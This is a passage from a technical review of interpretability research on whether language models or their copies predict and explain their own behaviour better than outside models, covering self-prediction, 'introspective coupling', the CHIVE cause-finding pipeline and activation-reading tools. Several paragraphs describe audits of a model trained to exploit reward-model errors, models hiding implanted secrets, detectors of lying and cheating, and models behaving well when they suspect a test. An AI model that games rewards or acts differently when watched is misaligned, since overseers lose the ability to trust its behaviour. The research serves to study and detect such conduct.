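The last column suggests that the copy predicts better because it shares Qwen3-8B's gaps in knowledge. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) measured Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this exam at 73%. An outsider that knew every correct answer but nothing about Qwen3-8B would predict its unaided choice about 73% of the time, which is close to Llama's 71.6%. To do better, the outsider would have to know which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong and which wrong letter it picks. A copy has the same gaps, so it may find that letter by answering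 the question itself. This explanation fits the results of other studies described below, but the experiment does not test it directly.

### Is a model better at explaining itself?

Li and colleagues' main claim, which they call the privileged access hypothesis, is that training a model to explain its own computations gives more accurate explanations than training a different model to explain them. The hint test supports this, because Llama and Qwen3-8B were each better than the other at explaining themselves, even though Qwen3-8B was the stronger interpreter overall.

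The feature descriptions allow a finer comparison because the researchers tried five starting points for the interpreter, with Llama-3.1-8B as the primary model. In the table, similarity means how closely a model's activations match those of Llama-3.1-8B on the same text. A language model judged the descriptions of new features against the database labels. For whole activations, which were not part of the training, the score is the correlation between where the description implies the pattern should be strong and where it is strong. All scores are out of 100.

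| Interpreter | Similarity | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Llama-3.1-8B | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (previous version) | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat version) | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | not given | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
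| No interpreter: label of the most similar known feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-70B is almost nine times the size of the primary model and much more capable, but it did worse than the small copy. One reason is that its activations have a different format. Each layer of the small model produces a list of 4,096 numbers and each layer of the large model produces a list of 8,192, so the researchers needed a conversion between them. When the conversion started from random values and was learned along with everything else, the large model scored 63.9 on new features and 12.6 on whole activations. These scores rose to 74.1 and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the conversion to bring the small model's converted activations as close as possible to the large model's own activations on the same text.

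Some of the outsider's disadvantage therefore came from translation. The table also shows that the previous version of Llama did as well as the exact copy, so the interpreter doesn't have to be the same model, and its advantage seems to depend on how similar it is to the primary model. But the most similar model doesn't always do best. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-2-9B as the primary model, its chat version scored 57.1, its exact copy 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B 34.5. Presumably the chat version was better at following the instructions, and this outweighed the small differences in its activations.

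Translation can't explain the results of the hint test, because every interpreter in it reads plain text. But that test included no outsider larger than the primary model, so the paper's only evidence that a copy beats a more capable outsider comes from describing features. That task doesn't involve predicting how a model would respond to a hypothetical input.

Li and colleagues call this self-explanation, although the fine-tuned copy is strictly a second model. They acknowledge that the term is loose, but argue that explaining the existing model is more useful than insisting on strict self-explanation. The practical finding is that the primary model's own weights are a good starting point for an interpreter, as they were for the proxies in the previous section.

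### Predicting one's own next word

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already found such an advantage in *Looking Inward*, where the model really was predicting itself. They fine-tuned language models on 30,000 questions about how the models would respond to a prompt. Each question was about a property of the response, such as its second character, whether a number would be even or odd, or whether the model would choose the option that brings more wealth. A model asked for the response itself could have ignored the hypothetical framing and simply answered the prompt. The models had to reply without reasoning in writing first.

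The researchers compared each model's predictions with its behaviour after this fine-tuning, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of that behaviour. On new types of prompt, Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, did so for Llama in 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

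Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its responses to prompts, but the new training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. If the model had been relying on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

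Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out in a single computation the word it would produce and then extracting the property, for example that the second character of "Fuji" is "u". The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the length of a response, the main character of a story or the sentiment of a film review. Self-simulation would explain these failures too, because a model can't compute a whole story or review before writing it.

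Llama-3.1-70B also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence its own answer. It predicted this with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found no advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on the same data from real conversations to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

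Karvonen and colleagues describe the earlier results for hints as mixed, because Binder and colleagues found no advantage and Li and colleagues did. The difference may come from what the interpreter has to predict. Li and colleagues asked for the exact letter the primary model would choose, which a copy of that model can find by answering the question itself. Karvonen and colleagues asked only whether an edit would change a behaviour, which depends on general tendencies that an outsider can learn from examples. If so, the findings are compatible, but the studies also used different models and data, and none varied only the type of question.

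Researchers also disagree about whether any of this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model that simulates its own next word uses its internal states, as it does for any task, but does not have to represent anything about those states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the results similarly, saying that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, and that this does not show they are aware of their own processing.

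Singh and colleagues also re-examined two other kinds of experiment. In one, language models had predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations, and their success looked like privileged access. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did just as well when they received only the numbers that represent the input words, before any further processing. Tests of interpreters therefore need to include an outsider with the same evidence, as the experiments of Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues did, because a good score alone doesn't establish an advantage.

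### Choosing a copy or an outsider

These results favour building an interpreter from a copy when the task is to predict exact answers or read activations. A copy also needs fewer examples. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, Li and colleagues' Llama copy had reached at least 71% of its final scores on new features, while Qwen3-8B had reached at most 35% of its own. When each label requires an experiment, labelling takes a lot of work, so needing fewer examples could be reason enough to choose a copy even where the final accuracies are close.

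If the question is only whether a change would affect the primary model's answer, a separate model may predict this as well as the primary model itself. A separate model may also be the only choice for an auditor who lacks the primary model's weights, although Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o without its weights, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This works only if the company offers fine-tuning for the exact model being examined, and it doesn't give access to activations.

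### When the primary model changes

An interpreter can become out of date when a company updates the model it was trained to predict. Suppose an interpreter predicts a loan model's decisions with 90% accuracy, and an update then reverses the decision on 20% of the hypothetical applications. If the interpreter's errors are unrelated to the reversals, it will be right on 90% of the unchanged cases and 10% of the reversed ones. Its overall accuracy will drop to 74%, and users won't be able to detect the drop from its answers alone.

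Guo and colleagues studied what happens to explanations when behaviour changes during training. Their set-up differs from that of Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, because here one network has to do both jobs. They start with Qwen3-8B, record how its answers change when they remove a cue such as a hint, and train the same model to state these changes. Training on explanations also alters the model's ordinary answers, so the loss has a second part that holds them near the original:

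loss = −log p(e | q) + λ · KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first part is the usual loss for training the model to answer the question q with the recorded explanation e. In the second part, p₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model assigns to an answer y given an ordinary input x, and p(y | x) is the probability that the current model assigns to it. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets how strongly training penalises the difference.

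Training still shifts the model's ordinary answers somewhat, so there are then two sets of correct explanations, one for the original model and one for the current model. All the training examples described the original, but the explanations matched the current model better, at about 88% compared with 78.5% in the hint task. When the two sets disagreed and the model's explanation matched one of them, it matched the current model in 79% of cases in the hint task, 82% when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit posts, and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

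The new behaviour may have been easier to predict. To check this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, about ten percentage points less than the changed model achieved when explaining itself. A copy of an earlier version can therefore explain a model well, but it may be less accurate than the model itself.

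Coupling disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the loss that held behaviour in place. The model's answers then drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. An experiment on the activations suggests that coupled models use some of the same computation to answer and to explain. With the full loss, replacing activations at a given position tended to shift the answer and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 without the part that held behaviour in place, and 0.20 in the untrained model.

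The tests most relevant to updates added other training alongside the explanation training. In one, Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense science questions about invented substances, without any explanations. The model could then say how removing a hint would change its answers to these questions in 90.5% of cases, and in 79.8% for nonsense questions it had never seen. A version trained on the same explanations but not on the nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining the updated model. That version is in the same position as a separate interpreter after the primary model is updated.

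Four more realistic additions, including real conversations with users and examples of unusually warm replies, had a milder effect. In every case, the updated model explained its own behaviour better than the version without the added training could.

It is still unclear when coupling occurs. Guo and colleagues propose that it requires the training explanations to agree often enough with the model's current behaviour. When they deliberately corrupted a share of the explanations, coupling appeared if at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60% or below. But coupling also appeared when all the explanations came from Llama, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Faster training made the behaviour drift further, yet it widened the gap in favour of the current model. The researchers count this as evidence against their proposal.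 Fine-tuning a set of added weights instead of the whole model, a common way to save money, produced coupling only when the set was fairly large.

Coupling also requires training the primary model itself, which can weaken its other abilities. General abilities mostly held up, but in one of the two combinations tested, a truthfulness score fell from 54.5 to 47.8 and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about five points. Each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, so the results don't show that its explanations would track other kinds of changes.

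A developer could still include explanation training in every update and avoid collecting new explanations each time. A separate interpreter doesn't change when the primary model is updated, even if it began as a copy, so its owner has to collect new responses and train it again. An outside auditor may not know that the primary model has been updated, but can find out by running it again on a sample of the old hypothetical inputs and counting how many responses have changed.

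## Predicting the causes of behaviour found in real conversations

The interpreters in the previous section learned mostly from cues that researchers had put into the prompt. Planted hints make an experiment easy to control, but they also narrow it. It is clear in advance which part of the input might matter and which behaviour to watch, so an interpreter can do well by learning how readily the primary model follows hints. Karvonen and colleagues, in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions. When a chatbot gives a real user a strange reply, the cause is not known in advance and could be a stray phrase anywhere in a long prompt.

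### From an odd reply to a tested cause

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which language models look for odd behaviour and then experiment on it. It produces test data in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The primary model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest involve tools or standing instructions.
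2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, reads the replies and rates how unexpected they are from 1 to 5. If the behaviour scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30% of the replies, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single reply. This question then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An Opus agent thinks of a possible cause, edits the prompt to test it and collects 30 new replies. Another model answers the fixed question for each reply, which gives the behaviour's rate before and after the edit. The agent runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, including some that test rival causes, and writes an explanation.
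4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers average five such scores and keep investigations that reach at least 8.

In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. In another, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript.

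Screening took the most manual work. Given only written criteria, the screening model chose dull and repetitive behaviours, so the researchers repeatedly reviewed its choices and built up a pool of 185 examples to guide it. The collection therefore partly reflects what the researchers found interesting. Each investigation for the test data cost about $1.90 in Opus fees.

### A function with misleading names

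The code error described at the start of this report came from this pipeline. A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script whose randomNum function takes the parameters "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, as if "max" were an upper limit.

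The agent tested several possible causes:

| Change to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| The names become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The names become "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
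| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The user asks for bugs in the function | 43% |

The pair of names caused the error, not the surrounding script, since the error persisted without the script. Other names that suggest limits also produced the error, though less often. An explanatory comment next to the misleading names made little difference.

The agent's report also rejects the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code to be helpful, because the error persisted when the user asked it to find bugs. But that request halved the error rate, which illustrates why the test labels come only from measured rates.

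### Turning experiments into test questions

Each investigation supplies up to four claims for the test, each predicting that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Under the rule given earlier, a claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" moved the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The comment moved it by about 13 points, so a claim about it would be false. The request for bugs moved it by about 43 points, so a claim about it would get neither label.

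The wide gap is a precaution against chance. If a behaviour's true rate is 50%, the rate in a sample of 30 replies will typically be off by about 9 points, and the difference between two such samples by about 13. The false claims are harder to judge than claims about random edits would be, because the agent had thought each one promising enough to test.

Karvonen and colleagues then filtered out behaviours with only a vague cause, such as a combination of story elements that leads a model to pick a particular name for a character. They also removed edits whose effect did not recur when another agent made them from a description, and edits that had changed several things at once. For Gemma, these filters and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main results therefore describe behaviours that occur fairly often and have a cause that someone can name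 and edit. The researchers also repeated the main comparisons on the unfiltered claims.

### Three tools that read activations

The first experiment tested whether existing tools for reading activations help a predictor judge these claims. The predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, a strong general model with no special training for the task. It received the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In one condition it had only this information, while in the others it could also call one of three tools up to five times.

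**Activation oracles** are language models that answer questions about activations, which they receive in place of some of the words in their prompts. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a primary model on about a million examples. Some were questions about an instruction the primary model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express doubt.

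**Natural-language autoencoders** need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together, both made from the primary model. One receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, and training minimises the error:

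loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the rebuilt activation, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers. Both networks are first trained on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the descriptions can turn into gibberish that the second network can still decode. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. However, the loss rewards descriptions that are useful to the second network, whether or not they are true. The descriptions often get the general theme right and the details wrong. For example, one description of a text on Korean history said it mentioned a particular chronicle that was not in the text.

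**Sparse autoencoders** also learn by rebuilding activations, but from a fixed dictionary of features, the patterns described in the previous section. They write each activation as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where the d's are the learned features and the a's state how strongly each one is present. Training keeps nearly all the a's at zero, so that a few features account for each activation. Language models had labelled the features beforehand, and the predictor saw the labels of the 15 strongest at each position it chose.

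None of these tools was trained on the primary model's responses to edited prompts. Like probes, they describe what the activations contain, so Belinkov's warning that information can be present without affecting the output applies to them too.

The predictor could read activations but could not change them or the prompt. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and changing activations can come close to that. This rule excludes methods that intervene, such as replacing activations. It also leaves the best achievable score unknown, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compare predictions made with each tool to predictions made from the conversation alone.

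### No improvement over reading the conversation

The scores below are for Gemma. Models from two other companies also served as predictors. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
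|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B as the primary model or on the unfiltered Gemma claims. Allowing between 2 and 10 calls, or reading more positions per call, changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is within chance variation. The researchers also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night adjusting the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not improve the scores.

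They repeated the test with Qwen3-8B reasoning in writing before it answered. With the conversation alone, the score was then 0.87, and the tools still did not improve it. But the written reasoning did not always reveal the cause. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies and attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

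The predictors made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was really an artefact of the program that had produced the code. Opus at first thought that Gemma would drop this explanation if it saw the fragment without the surrounding code. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation at every word of the explanation and never mentioned the surrounding code. From this, Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association between the fragment and compiler optimisation.

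In another case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped using it when the agent changed that setting. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned listing famous streamers. Opus lowered its probability that the setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32, and so got the answer wrong.

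In both cases the descriptions named relevant topics, but this did not show what caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues searched the autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. They found one for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching every position in the conversation, rather than just those Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues supporting the claim appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the conversation alone.

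Without a stated link, Opus tended to conclude that the edit would make no difference. With the autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Because slightly more of the test's claims were true than false, overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

A further reason may apply to activation oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Such answers look impressive to a reader who has only the activations, but they would add nothing for a predictor that already has the conversation.

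### Why the tools had worked before

Researchers had previously tested these tools mostly on models with implanted secrets. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used 20 models, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. When the secret was the user's gender, the best earlier method of this kind used sparse autoencoders.

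Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its replies during training. Its training data included invented documents describing 52 such errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Auditing agents with a natural-language autoencoder could find out that the model knew about these errors, even without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in this audit. In earlier work, they had helped only when their own training data included the invented documents.

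Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tool has to find. Narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations, so an auditor can look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. If a model's activations contain "gold" when the user has only said hello, "gold" is probably the secret word. In the randomNum case, the activations should contain "max" and "min" because those names are in the prompt. The predictor needs evidence of whether the names produced the error, which the tools rarely provide.

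This account fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The tasks also differ in that an auditor has to come up with a hypothesis, whereas the predictor only has to judge one it is given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their tool particularly useful for coming up with hypotheses. In one of their examples, an early version of a model answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which only the prompts had been translated.

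Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this requires a tool. They described four behaviours from that paper to two older models, Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This is suggestive, but the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have unintentionally included helpful details.

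The tools may have failed because activations don't record which part of the prompt caused a behaviour, in which case a tool would also need access to the weights. Or activations may record it in a form that current tools miss, and training the tools on CHIVE's results could help. The experiment covers only causes that someone can remove with an edit. Developers mostly want these tools for cases where no clean edit is possible, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues count their result as negative evidence for those cases too, though it is indirect.

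### Training on the outcomes

In the second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of records to train interpreters, fine-tuning copies of two primary models on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims with "yes" or "no" as the answer. Opus investigated the small Qwen3-8B. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so a stronger model's choice of experiments could not explain any improvement. To save money, the agents ran fewer experiments and collected 10 replies per prompt instead of 30, which makes the training labels noisier than the test labels.

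Both copies predicted much better than the untrained models on new investigations from WildChat and on conversations from Petri, a tool in which one language model leads another through difficult scenarios. On every set, their scores were within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversations but had no training on either primary model. A capable model can evidently predict much of a prompt edit's effect from the conversation alone, and the training brought a small model up to that level.

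On the unfiltered claims, the trained copies were slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Most of this advantage came from behaviours with vague causes. Records of a model's past behaviour may help most in these cases, because an interpreter can learn tendencies from them that it could not infer from a single prompt.

The researchers then returned to planted hints, which had not been part of the training. In one test, users gave their own opinion of someone's conduct before asking for the primary model's. In the other, exam questions contained a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The table shows how often each predictor answered that removing the cue would change the primary model's answer.

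| Primary model | Predictor | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

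Before training, Qwen3-8B said "yes" to almost everything. Afterwards it did better than Opus on opinions, but it still said the exam cue mattered in about half the cases where the cue made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B said "no" too often, and even after training it missed most cases where a cue had an effect. Its probabilities ranked the cases much better than its answers suggest, so a lower threshold for "yes" would have helped. The improvement carried over to a kind of question absent from the training, which Karvonen and colleagues say no earlier training of this sort had achieved.

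In the previous section, a copy of the primary model had no advantage over an outside model trained on the same claims. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports an advantage after training that included CHIVE-style data. Its interpreter, which shares the primary model's weights, scored 0.907 on average at detecting behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating. Two larger outside models with the same training scored 0.684 and 0.647.

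The two findings are hard to compare because most of these tests concern what the primary model has just done, rather than what it would do after an edit. The size of the gap may also be misleading, because another outside model scored 0.828 without this training. The two trained outsiders therefore probably had difficulties beyond their lack of access to the primary model's weights.

### Training on written explanations

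A yes-or-no predictor can only assess a cause that someone has already suggested. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write the investigation's full report, including the causes and supporting experiments, when asked why they behaved as they did.

On planted hints, Qwen3.5-397B correctly judged whether the cue had caused the behaviour in 68% of cases after training, up from 59% before and slightly above Opus's 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. After training, it cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it had not, so it had learned to mention the cue without learning to tell when the cue was responsible.

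To test the explanations on new investigations, the researchers gave the conversation and the explanations to five other language models, called readers here, and asked them to judge the usual claims. The untrained models' explanations made no difference to the readers' accuracy. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Strong readers could already predict well from the conversation, and the explanations contained specific, confident and often false statements about what an edit would do.

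Karvonen and colleagues think these tests may understate what the models learned, because a long conversation can have several causes and a good explanation may not mention the cause named in the claim. They also checked explanations of behaviours with a single clear trigger, such as one phrase in the prompt, and the trained models named the trigger more often than the untrained ones. But the same pipeline produced both the training explanations and the correct answers, so the models may partly have learned what kind of cause the pipeline's investigator tends to report.

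## Why predict a response when the primary model can be run

Anyone who can run the primary model can find out how it responds to a hypothetical input without an interpreter. To learn what the loan model would do with an income of £45,000, a bank employee changes the number and runs the model again. This gives the true answer and takes almost no compute, and if the bank updates the model, another run gives the new answer. An interpreter gives only a guess, and training it takes many runs of the primary model. Karvonen and colleagues accept this objection to their own experiments, writing that predicting the effect of an edit well is "not useful in itself", because one could run the edited prompt instead.

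A prediction might still be useful if nobody can write the hypothetical text exactly, there are too many hypotheticals to run, access to the primary model is limited or has ended, or nobody knows which hypothetical to try.

### When nobody can write the exact text

The review that the diner in the earlier example would have written after a bad lobster doesn't exist, so nobody can run the classifier on it or train a proxy on it. Wu and colleagues trained their proxies on crowdworkers' edits and matching reviews, so the proxies predict the classifier's output on texts of those kinds. Someone who can obtain such substitutes for training can usually obtain one for the diner's review and run the classifier on that substitute.

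In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the substitute text. They told it which concept to change and which to keep fixed, then ran the primary model on the edited text. They compared this method with choosing a substitute from existing texts by matching.

Their own matching method trains a network to judge which texts are similar. ChatGPT helps only during training, by writing correct edits, which change the intended concept, and wrong ones, which change another. The network learns to rate a review x as more similar to a good substitute x₊ than to a bad one x₋:

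loss = −log [ e^(s(x, x₊)/τ) / (e^(s(x, x₊)/τ) + e^(s(x, x₋)/τ)) ]

Here s is the similarity and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is about 0.13 if the good substitute has a similarity of 0.8 and the bad one 0.6, and about 2.13 if those values are swapped. The full loss adds six such comparisons, which train the network to rank correct edits first, then real reviews with the right labels, then wrong edits, then real reviews with the wrong labels.

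The table gives results on the restaurant reviews in CEBaB. The error is the average of the three distances described earlier, taken over 24 changes and five primary models. The times are for one substitute text per explanation, on 2023 systems.

| Source of the substitute | Error, one text | Error, ten texts | Seconds for 1 explanation | Seconds for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by a small model fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 84 |
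| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.52 | 252 |
| Match chosen by the trained network | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Match with the same concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 | – | – |

Using ten texts helped every method. Gat and colleagues explain this by assuming that each substitute's output differs from the ideal output by a random error that averages zero, so the errors partly cancel. A shared bias would not cancel. If ChatGPT always wrote complaints that were too mild, ten of its edits would also be too mild on average.

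These edits did about as well as the proxies. For BERT, ChatGPT's single edits had an L2 error of 0.45, the same as the proxies trained on human edits, and using ten edits by the small fine-tuned model gave an error of 0.36. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different set-ups. Gat and colleagues also see a major disadvantage in needing a separate proxy for each primary model, whereas one edited review can be run through any number of primary models. The missing text is therefore a reason to look for good substitutes, but not to train an interpreter.

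But language models don't always write the intended text. In one example from Gat and colleagues, a patient reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the researchers want to know how a milder cough would affect a diagnosis model's output. Coughing can cause a sore throat, so the sore throat should stay the same if the question is about the cough alone, but may improve if the question includes the cough's consequences. GPT-4 kept the sore throat the same when asked to change only the cough. When the researchers mentioned that the cough could affect the throat, GPT-4 made the sore throat milder in one version and left it nearly unchanged in another.

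### Choosing between edits and matches

Edits had the advantage on CEBaB, but all five matching methods beat them on the newer benchmark of Toker and colleagues. The best of the five relied on a network fine-tuned for the primary model's task. It resembles a method that Gat and colleagues had tried on CEBaB, which did no better with one match than choosing a review at random. Each benchmark may favour substitutes that resemble its own reference texts, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

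Edits are the better choice for a few questions about changes that affect only a sentence or two, or for comparing several primary models. They also don't require a collection of labelled texts. Matching suits an organisation that already has many texts from the same source and needs explanations immediately or in the thousands. For 100 explanations, the trained network was about 900 times faster than ChatGPT. After training, matching also avoids sending private texts to an outside company. Gat and colleagues got about the same accuracy when ChatGPT, rather than people, supplied the concept labels. In either case, a small set of careful human edits of the user's own material would be a better guide than a published ranking.

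### When there are too many edits to run

Suppose an investigator wants to know why Gemma gives the wrong range for the randomNum function and has thought of 100 edits, only one of which matters. Testing each with 30 replies takes 3,000 runs of the primary model. If an interpreter first ranks the edits and the investigator tests only the top ten, the investigation needs only 100 predictions and 300 runs.

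This saves little if the right edit is not in the top ten. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the best predictors gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one about 81% of the time. At that rate, on average, about 19 of the 99 irrelevant edits would rank above the relevant one. The table estimates how often each plan would find the relevant edit, assuming the interpreter's scores for relevant and irrelevant edits follow bell curves of equal width.

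| Plan | Predictions | Runs | Chance of testing the right edit with 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 edits | 0 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Rank them, test the top 10 | 100 | 300 | about 50% |
| Rank them, test the top 50 | 100 | 1,500 | about 90% |
| Run each edit 3 times, then test the promising ones | 0 | about 480 | over 99% |

The last plan doesn't use an interpreter. It keeps every edit for which at most one of three replies contains the error. At the real error rates in this case, 87% with the original prompt and 3% after the parameters are renamed, the renaming would almost always pass, along with about five irrelevant edits. The plan works this well because the renaming has such a large effect. An edit that only reduced the error rate to 37% would pass about 69% of the time. An interpreter might also do better than the table suggests, because many of 100 arbitrary edits would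 be easier to dismiss than the false claims in the experiments.

Training also costs money. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $0.90 in fees to Anthropic for each investigation in their training data, roughly half the price of one in their test data. The 28,330 training investigations for Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000, not counting the runs of Qwen3-8B itself. If a prediction costs as much as a run, ranking the edits and testing the top ten saves 2,600 runs per case, so the number of cases needed to recover this cost is

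cases = 26,000 / (2,600 × c) = 10 / c

where c is the price of a run in dollars. At one cent per run this is 1,000 cases, and at a tenth of a cent it is 10,000. The true figures are higher because the training data also requires runs. With 5 to 8 experiments per investigation and 10 replies per experiment, the total is 1.4 to 2.3 million runs, which at one cent each would raise the 1,000 cases to between about 1,500 and 1,900.

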